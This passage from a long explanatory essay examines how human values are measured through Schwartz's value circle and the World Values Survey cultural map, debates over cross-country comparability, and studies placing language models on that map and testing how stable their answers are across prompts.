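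The meta-analysis also found only weak "conflict" between opposing values in uncentred answers. Even in the three clusters that fitted well, the lowest correlations between opposite values ranged from −0.20 to 0.04, after correction for measurement error. So people who rate achievement highly rate benevolence lower than their other answers would suggest, but not usually low. Steinmetz and colleagues think that response habits hide some of the conflict, which is likely.

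### What Schwartz and his co-authors make of it

Schwartz has never denied the pattern, and his descriptions of it have become blunter. In *The structural organization of human values*, Bilsky, Janik and Schwartz (2011) found that the circle held across Europe and that the contrast between growth and protection was sharper in more developed societies. They wrote that the model fits "somewhat less well" in less developed ones. Strack and Dobewall objected to "somewhat", pointing out that in the same study the strength of the contrast correlated with a country's level of development at 0.85 in absolute value.

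Seven years later, Rudnev and colleagues, with Schwartz as a co-author, analysed 376 samples from 104 countries and three kinds of questionnaire. They concluded that values tend to form one dimension in less developed countries and two in more developed ones. In every sample, openness opposed conservation and self-enhancement opposed self-transcendence. As national income rose, the correlations between neighbouring higher-order values moved towards zero, while those between opposites hardly changed after controlling for education. The formula above implies this pattern if people in richer countries vary more on the growth–protection axis.

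Rudnev and colleagues centred the scores, which alone would make four unrelated values correlate at about −0.33. A negative correlation between neighbours is therefore partly due to centring. The change with income is better evidence, because it also appeared when they repeated the analysis without centring.

Their explanation draws on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's idea that people turn to personal growth after meeting their basic needs. Where most people worry about survival, few put growth first, so there is little variation for a second axis to capture. An earlier study they describe sorted Europeans into five types by their values. One type, with about 20% of respondents, gave high importance to both openness and self-transcendence, but in some of the less developed countries no respondents belonged to it.

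A rival explanation is that people in poorer countries have less experience with questionnaires and distinguish less between the items when they answer. Rudnev and colleagues reply that a measurement flaw would be unlikely to appear across three questionnaires and many kinds of samples. This is a good argument against a flaw in particular items, but a weaker one against general unfamiliarity with surveys. Among countries with similar incomes, however, those with more years of schooling had simpler structures, the opposite of what we would expect if unfamiliarity with questionnaires were the cause. Rudnev and colleagues did not expect this either, and they suggest it could be a side effect of the link between schooling and income.

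The contrast between social and personal focus seems close to universal, unlike the contrast between growth and self-protection. A researcher who uses the full circle in a poor country may be separating two values that people there barely distinguish.

### Seven values, ten or nineteen?

Even in Europe, the ten values do not always separate. Davidov, Schmidt and Schwartz (2008), in *Bringing Values Back In*, analysed the 21-item questionnaire in 20 countries and had to merge some neighbouring pairs, which left seven distinct values. This result is less of a problem for a theory of a continuum, which Schwartz compares to the colour circle, than for a theory of ten separate values. People can disagree about whether there is a boundary between blue and turquoise and still agree that turquoise lies between blue and green.

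Some arithmetic shows why the slices are so fragile. Suppose that the ten values are evenly spaced, 36 degrees apart, and that people vary equally in every direction. Apart from noise, two values then correlate at the cosine of the angle between them:

| Steps apart on the circle | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.81 | 0.31 | −0.31 | −0.81 | −1 |

Factor analysis will often treat two neighbouring values that correlate at 0.81 as one, because most values are measured with only two items and respondents' habit of agreeing pushes all correlations upwards. But merging a pair doesn't disturb the rest of the sequence, in which correlations fall steadily towards the far side of the circle. Strack and Dobewall make the same point when they measure countries on continuous axes, which need no boundaries between values.

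With 19 evenly spaced values, neighbours would correlate at 0.95, yet the PVQ-RR can still separate them, partly because each value has three similarly worded items that share something beyond their position on the circle. In 13 groups, for example, Schwartz and Cieciuch had to allow for two of the achievement items, having ambitions and being successful, being closer to each other than to the third, winning recognition. They tested each higher-order value separately, and achievement and the two kinds of power met all their standards without adjustments in only 22 of the 49 groups. How many values a study finds therefore depends partly on how finely its authors wrote the questions.

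### Which comparisons between countries are safe?

Even for the seven merged values, the 21-item version had metric invariance (equal loadings) but not scalar invariance (equal intercepts as well), so researchers can use it to compare correlations across countries but not average scores. The PVQ-RR has the same limitation. Across the 49 groups, loadings were equal for three of the four higher-order values and nearly equal for self-enhancement, but intercepts were not equal for any of the four.

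Comparisons between countries are more promising when the countries are fewer and more similar. Cieciuch and colleagues used an early 57-item version of the questionnaire, minus nine items that performed poorly, with about 3,000 respondents across eight countries. An earlier test on the same data required exactly equal baselines, and 10 of the 19 values passed. Cieciuch and colleagues instead allowed the baselines to differ slightly between countries, assuming that the differences average zero and have a small variance. With a variance of 0.01, for example, about 95% of the differences would fall within 0.2 of zero. All 19 values passed this test. They cite simulations in which differences this small did not distort comparisons, but say that researchers don't yet know exactly how much difference is tolerable. The eight countries were Finland, Germany, Israel, Italy, New Zealand, Poland, Portugal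 and Switzerland, so the result is weak evidence that, say, Finland can be compared with Ghana.

The problem also arises within countries. In the Chinese study, averages could be compared between men and women but not between age groups. An apparent generation gap in values could therefore come from differences in how people of different ages answer the questions.

Schwartz and Cieciuch argue that equal loadings are enough to compare groups' value hierarchies. This is debatable, because a value's rank depends on its average, and unequal baselines distort averages. Rankings based on large, consistent gaps are safer. After centring answers given on a 1-to-6 scale, the median group scored 0.79 on caring for people close to oneself and −1.40 on dominance over others. Only an enormous difference in baselines could reverse that order. The median scores for societal and personal security differ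 by only 0.04, so their order should be given little weight.

### What the list may leave out

The Schwartz circle can be accurate about the values it includes and still omit others. The 18-country search for missing values found none, but later researchers found a candidate, animal welfare. *Testing and Extending Schwartz Refined Value Theory Using a Best–Worst Scaling Approach* reports three studies, with 784, 439 and 383 participants, that supported it as a distinct value. Participants had to choose between values instead of rating each one, so they could not rate every value as important. The 19 existing values also held up under this method, which matters because most of the evidence for them comes from a single questionnaire.

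Schwartz's theory can accommodate animal welfare because it allows the circle to be divided into any number of values. But a value many people hold can go unmeasured if nobody wrote an item for it. The questionnaire's 57 portraits include care for nature but not animal welfare, and a person can worry about battery hens without caring much about forests.

Psychologists have also looked for gaps in the circle by starting from dictionaries, in Estonian and in a comparison of the Netherlands, Austria and Spain. They collect words that could name a value, ask people how important each one is, and use factor analysis to group them. This avoids deriving the list from a theory of what human beings need. But someone still has to decide which words name values, and the method gives more weight to topics that a language has many words for.

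*An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* checks the circle against a rival questionnaire by mapping the 19 values together with six from the Basic Value Survey, which derives from a different theory. Most of the six landed near Schwartz values with similar content. For example, the rival theory's "promotion" values (power, prestige and success) landed near power. The exception was a group containing beauty, knowledge and maturity, which landed in the stimulation region. Love of beauty has little to do with thrill-seeking, so the circle may not capture this part of life well. But the placement is only weak evidence, because the map had a high stress of 0.25 and the researchers thought that a third dimension mostly separated the two questionnaires' formats.

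### How well do values predict behaviour?

The same study set out to compare seven value measures as predictors of behaviour. Four were excluded, most of them because their items were too inconsistent. The remaining three were the PVQ-RR, the Basic Value Survey and a social value orientation task, in which people repeatedly divide points between themselves and a stranger. The table shows how much of the variation in three outcomes each measure explained among 236 psychology students in Cardiff, adjusted for the number of scores each measure provides.

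| Measure | Prosocial behaviour | Mental health | Environmental behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVQ-RR (19 values) | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Basic Value Survey (6 values) | 6% | 3% | 8% |
| Social value orientation | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% |

The PVQ-RR predicted all three outcomes best, and it still added to the prediction when the researchers entered the other measures first. The points task explained almost none of the variation in prosocial behaviour, although the researchers had expected it to be the best predictor because sharing points is itself a prosocial act. Even all 19 values together explained at most a quarter of the variation in each outcome.

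Much of the success with environmental behaviour came from one value, care for nature. It correlated at 0.48 with acts such as switching off lights, so it alone accounts for 23% of the variation in them, about as much as the adjusted figure for all 19 values together. If both scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.48 means that about 66% of the people in the top half for care for nature are also in the top half for environmental behaviour, compared with 50% if there were no relationship. The highest correlation with prosocial behaviour was 0.29, again for care for nature, and the equivalent figure is 59%.

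These correlations probably overstate the link between values and behaviour somewhat, because the students reported both in the same survey, and someone who wants to look green can exaggerate both. Of the 236 students, 212 were women, so it is unclear how far the results extend to other people. But a sample this uniform may vary less in its values than the general public does, which would make the correlations smaller.

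In a Brazilian study, Torres, Schwartz and Nascimento (2016) addressed the problem of self-reports by also questioning people who knew and worked with the respondents. They drew up a set of everyday behaviours for each of the 19 values and asked both groups how often the respondents did these things. They conclude that the behaviours follow the same pattern of compatibility and conflict as the values. But they chose each behaviour because it seemed to express one value in particular, so they tested values where an effect was most likely to appear. Most of what people do serves several values at once, and also depends on habit, money and other people.

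## How does the World Values Survey map work, and can countries be compared on it?

Researchers can use Schwartz's questionnaire to study how values relate to each other, but they have trouble comparing its average scores across countries. The Inglehart–Welzel map plots each country's average as one point, and it is interesting only because it shows which countries are far apart.

The World Values Survey grew out of the European Values Study of 1981, and the two programmes still pool their data. National teams interview representative samples in waves. *Understanding shifting values in the UK and the world*, from the Policy Institute at King's, reports a total of more than 450,000 people in 120 countries since 1981. The World Values Survey's seventh wave nominally ran from 2017 to 2022, but it closed in April 2024 after late data arrived from Uzbekistan and India. The joint file for 2017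 to 2022 covers 102 surveys, with more than 156,000 respondents from 92 countries and regions, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. An eighth wave began in January 2024 and should run through 2026, according to the Center for Political Studies' *World Values Survey*. The European Values Study started its new round in the first country in December 2025, according to its *Survey 2026*.

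Inglehart and Welzel read the map through modernisation theory, the idea that economic development changes what people believe and want in predictable ways. They expect people to rely less on religion and inherited authority as industry replaces farming, which moves a country up the vertical axis from traditional to secular-rational. Later, when services and knowledge work replace industry and most people have grown up taking survival for granted, they expect people to put more weight on choosing their own lives, which moves the country right, from survival to self-expression. Rich countries therefore cluster at the upper right and poor ones at the lower left. Russia is an exception, very secular but far to the left, and so is the United States, which is far to the right but more traditional than other rich countries.

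### Ten questions

Inglehart first computed the two axes in 1997, from 22 questions asked in 43 societies. In *Modernization, Cultural Change and Democracy* (2005), he and Welzel cut the list to ten. They needed questions that every wave had asked in the same form, and with the full list, a country that skipped even one question would have dropped out. The shorter axes correlate with the longer ones at 0.95 and 0.96, so they measure nearly the same thing.

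The table gives each item in its traditional or survival form. The book reports one set of loadings from national averages and another from individual answers.

| Item | What it records | Loading, countries | Loading, people |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Traditional** | | | |
| God is very important in my life | Religious commitment | 0.91 | 0.70 |
| Children should learn obedience and faith rather than independence and determination | Priority for children | 0.88 | 0.61 |
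| Abortion is never justifiable | Moral judgement | 0.82 | 0.61 |
| Strong national pride | Feeling | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| More respect for authority would be good | Opinion | 0.73 | 0.51 |
| **Survival** | | | |
| Economic and physical security before self-expression | Priority for the country | 0.87 | 0.59 |
| Not very happy | Feeling | 0.81 | 0.59 |
| Homosexuality is never justifiable | Moral judgement | 0.77 | 0.58 |
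| Has not signed a petition and would not | Act | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| You have to be very careful about trusting people | Belief about others | 0.46 | 0.44 |

Few of these survey items measure values in Schwartz's sense, which requires a goal that holds across situations. Happiness is a state, and signing a petition is an action. Trust is a belief about how other people behave, and distrust may be accurate if the people around you are dishonest. The questions on abortion and homosexuality each ask about one specific subject, so the answers are attitudes. Respondents rate each on a scale from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable), according to *World Value Survey Data*.

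The two items about priorities come closest. The item on children (the "autonomy index") combines respondents' choices among qualities that a child should learn. The item on security (the "post-materialism index") asks respondents which aims their country should put first. *Postmaterialist Values and the Shift from Survival to Self‐Expression Values* (Inglehart, 2007) lists aims such as maintaining order and fighting rising prices on one side, and freedom of speech and more say in government on the other. Inglehart makes people choose because almost everyone would rate all of these highly, which is close to Schwartz's reason for centring. But a person can want the government to fight inflation without caring much about money.

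Inglehart and Welzel reply that the ten items are only indicators of something much broader. They are right, as other correlates of the horizontal axis show. Across countries, survival values correlate at 0.86 with agreeing that men make better political leaders, at 0.76 with not having recycled anything, and at 0.73 with not rating one's own health as very good. Poor health is not a value, so the axis seems to track a broader condition of society, in which security, health, tolerance and political activity rise together and people's values are one part.

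### From answers to coordinates

Researchers have computed countries' positions on the map in two ways. For the 2005 book, Inglehart and Welzel averaged the answers to each question within each country, then ran a factor analysis on about 200 sets of national averages. Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, follow a procedure that starts with individual answers and averages at the end.

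Researchers first standardise the answers to each of the ten questions, subtracting the overall mean and dividing by the standard deviation, so that a ten-point question doesn't outweigh a four-point one. Principal component analysis (PCA) then reduces each person's ten answers to two weighted sums. Varimax rotation turns the two axes so that each question correlates strongly with one and as weakly as possible with the other. A fixed formula rescales each person's two resulting scores to the map's units. A country's position is the average of its respondents' scores, weighted to match its population.

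A weighted sum of averages equals the average of the weighted sums, so with the same weights, it makes no difference whether the averaging comes first or last. But the weights differ because they come from correlations between countries in the book and from correlations between people in the later procedure.

Take an invented country, Norland, whose people average 6 on the homosexuality question. If respondents everywhere average 4, with a standard deviation of 3.2, Norland's standardised answer is (6 − 4) / 3.2, or about 0.63. Suppose that this and the other nine answers combine to 0.6 on the survival versus self-expression component and −0.5 on the traditional versus secular-rational one. The rescaling gives

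x = 1.81 × 0.6 + 0.38 = 1.47

y = 1.61 × (−0.5) − 0.01 = −0.82.

Norland is in the lower right of the map, which means it is traditional but self-expressive. The closest real country on the map would be Ireland, which Inglehart and Welzel predicted would score 1.44 for self-expression values and −0.84 for secular-rational values in 2005.

Rescaling never changes the order of countries along an axis, but it does affect distances. One unit of the horizontal component covers 1.81 units of the map and one unit of the vertical component covers 1.61, so the map stretches horizontal differences about 12% more than vertical ones. Nothing about human values determines these constants, yet they can change which of two countries is closer to Norland.

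The axis names are even looser. In the 2005 book, the horizontal axis stands for tolerance, trust, well-being and civic activism. The World Values Survey's *WVS Cultural Map* (2023) describes it as showing how free people are from obligations to kin when they plan their lives, although none of the five questions mentions kin. The same page calls the drift of countries towards the upper right an "emancipatory moral progression", although the surveys can show only that countries have moved, not that the movement is progress.

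### 71% of what?

In the 2005 book, the two axes explain 71% of the variation between countries, 46% for the vertical axis and 25% for the horizontal. If the ten questions were unrelated, two axes would explain about 20%, so country averages are strongly correlated across the questions.

But the two axes account for 71% of the variation in only ten questions, which Inglehart and Welzel picked because they belonged to these axes. They say that five questions about religion would have given a tighter cluster, but that they preferred a broad one. In the earlier analysis of 43 societies, which used more than twenty questions, the axes accounted for "over half" of the variation.

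The figure also describes country averages. When Inglehart and Welzel analysed the same ten questions person by person, the axes explained 26% and 13%, or 39% together. Part of the drop is ordinary survey noise, which cancels out when one averages over a thousand people. But averaging also removes real differences between people. For example, happiness and trust could be unrelated among people within every country, yet their country averages could line up perfectly if richer countries had more of both. Statisticians call the mistake of inferring patterns among individuals from group averages the ecological fallacy.

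In *Changing Mass Priorities* (2010), Inglehart and Welzel argue that differences between countries are much larger than those within them, and they have good evidence for this when comparing groups. University-educated Americans are 2.5 times as far on the map from university-educated Germans as they are from other Americans, and almost four times as far from university-educated Japanese. Nationality predicts people's answers to the survey questions better than education, income or sex.

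For individuals, the claim is hard to reconcile with the rescaling formula. Inglehart and Welzel draw the average spread of people within a country as an ellipse covering a tiny fraction of the map. But component scores normally have a standard deviation of 1 across all respondents, which the formula turns into 1.81 map units on the horizontal axis. The positions that Inglehart and Welzel predicted for countries in 2005 have a standard deviation of only about 1.0. Since the variances within and between countries add up to the total, the standard deviation within a typical country must be about 1.5 units, larger than the standard deviation between countries. Nationality can therefore be the best single predictor of a person's position and still predict it poorly. For example, Portugal and Poland were about one unit apart in those predictions. If people in both countries follow a bell curve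 with a standard deviation of 1.5 units, a randomly chosen Portuguese person is further towards self-expression than a randomly chosen Pole about 69% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

### What a country's position is good for

Countries' positions on the map are very stable, correlating from one wave to the next at 0.95 on the horizontal axis and 0.92 on the vertical. Other survey programmes get similar answers to similar questions. For example, the share of people who never attend religious services correlates at 0.97 between the World Values Survey and the European Social Survey across 22 societies. Inglehart and Welzel also note that Schwartz, using different questions and kinds of samples, found very similar groupings among 76 countries.

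Positions are also fairly predictable. Inglehart and Welzel (2005), in *Exploring the Unknown*, predicted where 64 societies would fall in the surveys of 1999 to 2001, using income per head, the make-up of the workforce, years of communist rule and a constant for each cultural zone, such as Latin America or Protestant Europe. A circle covering less than 2% of the map would typically contain both the predicted and the actual position. Some of that accuracy was to be expected, because the zone constants came from earlier surveys and 52 of the 64 societies had taken part in one, though the other 12 had not.

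A country's wealth is a good predictor of where it falls on the horizontal axis, between survival and self-expression, but its religious and colonial past matters more than wealth on the vertical axis, which measures how traditional it is. On the horizontal axis, economic variables alone explain 76% of the variation between countries, and adding the cultural zones raises that only to 79%. On the vertical axis, economic variables alone explain 33%, the zones alone 56%, and both together 76%.

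The most striking correlations are with institutions. Self-expression values correlate at 0.81 with income per head across 86 countries and at 0.85 with an index of effective democracy across 90. Inglehart and Welzel also adjusted both the 1990 level of self-expression values and the change in democracy between the mid-1980s and the early 2000s for earlier democracy. After this adjustment, self-expression values explained about half of the change in democracy. This is better evidence than a simple correlation because it concerns what happened next.

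None of this shows that people in different countries mean the same thing by the same answer. In the earlier example of a country where people can lose their jobs for signing a petition, fear would lower the score in every wave and every survey programme, so the result would be stable but still wrong as a measure of what people want. The score would also correlate with democracy, because signing petitions is most dangerous in the least democratic countries. Similarly, if people in rich countries are happier for reasons unrelated to self-expression, some of the index's correlation with income comes from including happiness in it.

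### Signs or ingredients?

In his 2013 book *Freedom Rising*, Welzel replaced the two axes with two indices. Secular values cover distance from religion, from authority and nation, from state institutions such as the police and courts, and from strict norms about things like tax cheating. Emancipative values cover four topics, with three questions each:

- autonomy, or wanting children to learn independence and imagination rather than obedience
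- choice, or acceptance of divorce, abortion and homosexuality
- equality of men and women in jobs, politics and education
- voice, or giving priority to free speech and to people's say in decisions

The index drops happiness, trust and petitions, which brings it much closer to values in the ordinary sense. It is also simpler to compute, because an analyst puts every answer on a scale from 0 to 1 and averages them instead of using PCA to set the weights.

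The change matters because it suggests a different idea of what an index is. A reflective measure treats answers as signs of an underlying trait, just as fever and chills are signs of an infection. Factor analysis is based on this idea. If the trait is real, the answers should correlate, and dropping one makes the measurement less precise without changing what it measures.

A formative measure treats the answers as ingredients:

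index = w₁ × answer₁ + w₂ × answer₂ + … + wₖ × answerₖ.

A score for heart-attack risk works this way. It might add up smoking, blood pressure and family history, which don't need to be related to each other for the score to be useful. But if a doctor drops smoking, the result is a different score, because the choice of factors defines the score. There is no separate "risk score" against which to check whether the list is right.

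If emancipative values are formative, Welzel defined them by choosing twelve questions and weighting the four topics equally. Other researchers can find the index useless, but not that it measures emancipative values badly, because the index defines what those values are. Two countries can also get the same overall score with different answers. If their autonomy and equality scores match, a country that scores 0.8 on choice and 0.2 on voice gets the same total as one with those two scores reversed. An AI developer who used the index as a target would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

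Lomazzi (2018), in *Using Alignment Optimization to Test the Measurement Invariance of Gender Role Attitudes*, points out that Inglehart and his co-authors have been inconsistent about how they build their measures. They say they combine items by theory, which is the formative approach, but they had used factor analysis, which is for reflective measures, to show that their two axes exist. She also cites van Vlimmeren, Moors and Gelissen, who object that a formative index captures the researcher's understanding of a concept and may miss the respondents' understanding of it.

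### The dispute over comparability

The dispute over the indices began in 2016, when José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested whether the questions used to measure post-materialism and emancipative values relate to one another in the same way in different countries. They concluded that the measures are not equivalent across countries. If they are right, a higher national average does not necessarily mean that people there care more about freedom.

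Welzel and Inglehart (2016), in *Misconceptions of Measurement Equivalence*, replied by rejecting the standard. The usual tests assume that a measure is valid only if its items correlate with each other, and that patterns among individuals take priority over patterns among countries. Welzel and Inglehart deny both assumptions. They argue that patterns among countries are facts in their own right, and that only links to things outside the questionnaire can show that a measure reflects reality. They even say that the items of an index can be entirely uncorrelated among individuals while the index is still strongly linked to other features of countries.

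It is reasonable to judge a formative index by how well it predicts outcomes. A heart attack risk score, for example, is useful if it predicts heart attacks, whether or not smoking and family history correlate with each other. Emancipative values do well on that test. But a risk score also depends on the quality of its ingredients. If one hospital measures blood pressure with a faulty cuff, its patients' scores can't be compared with other patients' scores, even if the score is formative. Similarly, if people in one country understand a question differently, that country's scores can't be compared with those of other countries.

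Sokolov (2018), in *The Index of Emancipative Values*, found that the index is not invariant across countries or cultural zones. He argued, using thought experiments as well as data, that emancipative values are a reflective construct rather than a formative one. He also found that the index combines value dimensions that relate differently to political outcomes, including effective democracy. This is a problem even on the formative view. If only some of the dimensions are related to democracy, a strong correlation between the whole index and democracy is misleading about which values matter.

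However, when Sokolov used the approximate approach that Cieciuch and colleagues had applied to Schwartz's values, he found that the "choice" component is a real dimension that researchers can compare across nations. Lomazzi found support for comparing some countries, but not all, on the World Values Survey's questions about gender roles, which overlap with the "equality" component. She analysed 89,320 respondents in 59 countries, and a conventional test supported comparing averages in 27 of them. A newer method called alignment, which looks for the solution with the fewest and smallest differences in loadings and baselines, supported it in 35.

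Welzel and three colleagues made a new argument in 2021 that failures of invariance often come from the arithmetic of the answer scale. When nearly everyone gives the lowest possible answer, there is little variation to correlate with anything else. This is common. In 24 of the societies covered by the 2005 book, at least 95% of people were on the disapproving half of the scale for homosexuality.

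An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose that in two countries people's attitudes to homosexuality and abortion follow bell curves and correlate at 0.6, but the survey lets them answer only "acceptable" or "unacceptable". In the first country, half of the people accept homosexuality and half accept abortion, so the answers correlate at 0.41. In the second, half accept abortion but only 5% accept homosexuality, so the answers correlate at 0.20. That correlation couldn't exceed 0.23 even if everyone who accepted homosexuality also accepted abortion. An analyst who compares 0.41 with 0.20 may conclude that the two questions mean something different in the second country, even though the attitudes are equally correlated in both.

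In *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues (2022) reject both the argument and the conclusion that failures of invariance are harmless. They point out that factor models for ordered categories can estimate the correlation between the attitudes behind the answers. In the example, such a model would recover a correlation of roughly 0.6 in both countries, removing the apparent difference. This seems to be enough to answer the claim that strong correlations cannot be recovered. It is less reassuring in practice, because the model has to assume how the hidden attitudes are distributed, and with a sample of 1,000 people the estimate for the second country depends on about 50 respondents.

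They also object that Welzel and colleagues give too little theoretical reason for treating values as formative. Links to outside outcomes, they argue, cannot replace a test of comparability, because interpreting those links already assumes comparability. In the petition example, an index that partly measures fear of the authorities will predict democracy very well, and its success will look like evidence that it measures a desire for freedom. Meuleman and colleagues add two examples of their own in which ignoring a lack of invariance substantially distorts the conclusions.

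In a rejoinder, Welzel and his colleagues maintained that differences in averages on closed scales mathematically produce non-invariance, so a failed test doesn't prove that people understood the questions differently. They also pointed again to how well the index predicts. They are right about the standard test, but whether the countries can be compared remains an open question. The index's predictive success can't settle it, for the reason Meuleman and colleagues give. Both sides would need evidence of how people in particular countries understand particular questions, and correlations between items or with democracy don't provide that directly.

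Some comparisons on the original map are safe whichever side is right. With loadings like those for individuals in the table above, each of the five questions on the horizontal axis gets a weight of roughly 0.3 to 0.4 in the component score. If people in one country misread one question so badly that their average answer shifts by a standard deviation, the country moves about 0.6 units on the map. Sweden and Kazakhstan were 4.4 units apart in the predictions for 2005, so even errors of that size on all five questions would not close the gap. Italy and Spain were less than 0.4 units apart, so a single misread question could reverse their order.

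## Where do language models land on the World Values Survey map?

A language model can also answer the map's ten questions, and its answers give it a position alongside the countries. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023) plotted OpenAI's GPT models this way. The final version, published in *PNAS Nexus* in September 2024, covers five models released between May 2020 and May 2024. Newer models have long since surpassed all five, but other researchers still use the procedure.

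Each prompt began with an instruction to respond as "an average human being", followed by the survey question, the answer scale and an instruction to reply with only a score or an option. Nine other versions used phrases such as "typical person" or "world citizen" instead. At temperature zero, each version produced one answer per question.

Tao and colleagues then converted each model's answers to map coordinates as they would a person's, using the means, standard deviations and weights from the human data. A model's position is the average over the ten versions of the prompt. Because the axes come only from the human data, the map can't show a dimension on which models differ from each other but people don't.

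GPT-4o was 0.20 map units from Finland and 4.10 from Jordan. GPT-3.5-turbo was closest to Sweden, and GPT-4-turbo to the Netherlands. All five models leaned towards self-expression, and as a group they were closest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Their positions varied much more on the vertical axis, where GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular and GPT-4-turbo was more traditional. Tao and colleagues suggest that the lean towards self-expression could come from the training text, the developers' values or the English prompts, but they can't separate these causes with their data.

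A model can land near Finland on the map without answering like a typical Finn. Finland's point is an average of the answers of people who differ widely from one another, while the model's point comes from a handful of single answers.

### Answering as a Jordanian or a Finn

Tao and colleagues also told the models to answer as someone born and living in a particular country. The table shows how far GPT-4o's answers with this prompt were from the country's real position.

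| Country | Distance, no country named | Distance, country named |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Average of 107 countries and territories | 2.42 | 1.57 |

Naming the country in the prompt helped for 71% of countries with GPT-4o and for 81% with GPT-4-turbo. It failed for Finland and Switzerland, even though GPT-4o started out very close to both. Without a country in the prompt, the model has one position, and some country has to be nearest to it. Its initial distance of 0.20 from Finland therefore does not show what GPT-4o can report about Finns. When the prompt asked for Finnish answers, the model missed by 2.43 units.

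Newer models do this much better. Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested four models on 40 countries: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Qwen3.6-Plus and Gemini 3.6 Flash. They asked for the percentage of people who would choose each option instead of a single answer, which is a fairer comparison with a national average. Their map uses smaller units, in which the average country is 0.40 from the centre. With no country named, the models were on average 0.49 to 0.62 from a country's latest position. Naming the country cut this to between 0.15 and 0.24, a reduction of 61–71%, compared with 35% for GPT-4o in the older study. Some of the improvement may come from the change in method.

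Three of the four models, all except Gemini, placed countries too far towards self-expression even when the prompt named them. On the vertical axis, Qwen placed them too far towards the secular side, and the other three models placed them too far towards the traditional side. Four of the five countries with the largest errors were in East or Southeast Asia.

The models' picture of each country was also somewhat out of date. Their answers best matched a survey that was, on average, 4.5 to 7 years older than the latest one, and naming the year of the latest survey hardly helped. Six countries, including Japan and Indonesia, had changed direction on the map since about 2000. The models reproduced both the change of direction and at least half of the movement in only four of 24 combinations of model and country.

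A prompt that names a country mainly tests what a model can report about that country's people. Whether the model has its own position on the map depends on how it answers without being told whom to imitate, and on whether those answers stay consistent.

### Twelve models and thirty wordings

*Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (Nguyen and Ahmad, 2026) repeated the original study with 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers, using a map drawn from the 88 countries with complete data. Each model answered the ten questions under 30 wordings, which put each of the original study's ten descriptions of the respondent in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. A friendly prompt might include "We'd love to hear your genuine perspective", and a combative one might include a demand for a direct and decisive answer.

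The table gives each model's average position in the neutral tone. The last column shows on how many questions the model's answers failed the steadiness test explained below.

| Model | Survival to self-expression | Traditional to secular-rational | Unsteady questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
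| Gemma2-2B | 0.88 | 2.11 | 5 of 10 |
| Phi3-Mini | 3.00 | −1.16 | 5 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2.72 | 3.77 | 7 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |
| Yi-6B | 3.28 | 0.53 | 9 of 10 |
| Llama3.1-8B | Not placed | Not placed | 4 of 8 |
| AceGPT-7B | Not placed | Not placed | 4 of 9 |

All ten models that Nguyen and Ahmad could place are on the self-expression side. The models' average position, (2.97, 0.59), is only 0.39 units from the one Nguyen and Ahmad take from the original study, (3.35, 0.50). But the individual models are widely scattered, which makes this agreement less impressive. On the vertical axis, six models are above zero and four below, and the three Qwen2.5 models, all from one developer, are up to 4.6 units apart.

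Some of these positions are more extreme than any country's is likely to be, probably in part because Nguyen and Ahmad standardised the answers using country averages, whereas Tao and colleagues used individual people's answers. Country averages vary less than individual answers, so dividing by their smaller standard deviation gives the same answer a more extreme score. Distances in the two studies may therefore not be in the same units.

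Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral-7B by up to 2.41 map units, which Nguyen and Ahmad describe as comparable to the distance between countries. Qwen2.5-3B moved by no more than 0.11. On average, both the friendly and the combative tone moved models towards self-expression and secular values. Answers to a single question can be even less stable than the overall position. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different rating from its first answer in 25 of the other 29 wordings.

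### When the noise is larger than the signal

Nguyen and Ahmad's test of steadiness is a noise-to-signal ratio, which they calculate for each model on each question:

ratio = (spread over random seeds + spread over wordings) / spread between models.

Each spread is a standard deviation. For the first, they gave a model the same prompt ten times with different random seeds, the numbers that determine which possible answer the program picks. For the second, they used the 30 wordings. For the third, they took each model's average answer to the question and measured how much those averages varied across models.

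Suppose a model's answers have a spread of 0.2 across random seeds and 0.5 across question wordings, and the average answers of different models have a spread of 0.6. The ratio is (0.2 + 0.5) / 0.6, or about 1.17. A ratio above 1 means the model's answers vary more than models typically differ from each other, so a single run of the survey can't reliably distinguish it from the average model.

Twelve models and ten questions give 120 model-question pairs, but refusals reduced these to 117. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of them, or 42%. Answers were least steady on abortion, with a median ratio of 1.38, and steadiest on children's qualities, with a median of zero. A larger model isn't necessarily steadier, since the ratio exceeded 1 on six questions for GPT-4o and on two for the smaller GPT-4o-mini.

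Adding the two sources of noise is deliberately strict. If seeds and wordings affect the answers independently, the combined spread is the square root of the sum of their squares. In the example, this is about 0.54, so the ratio falls from 1.17 to 0.90. Under this rule, about 37 of the pairs that Nguyen and Ahmad list, roughly a third of the total, still have a ratio above 1 and are therefore unreliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the ratio probably understates the noise, because Anthropic's interface has no seed setting and the spread over seeds is zero by construction.

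The ratio's denominator is the spread between models, not between countries. In the worked example, using a spread of 2 between countries instead would give 0.7 / 2, or 0.35. If every model rated homosexuality between 9 and 10, the models' averages would barely differ, so a little noise would push the ratio far above 1, even though all of the models would clearly be closer to Sweden than to Jordan on this question. So while a high ratio is a good reason to doubt that one model is more secular than another, it is a poor reason to doubt that both differ from Jordanians.

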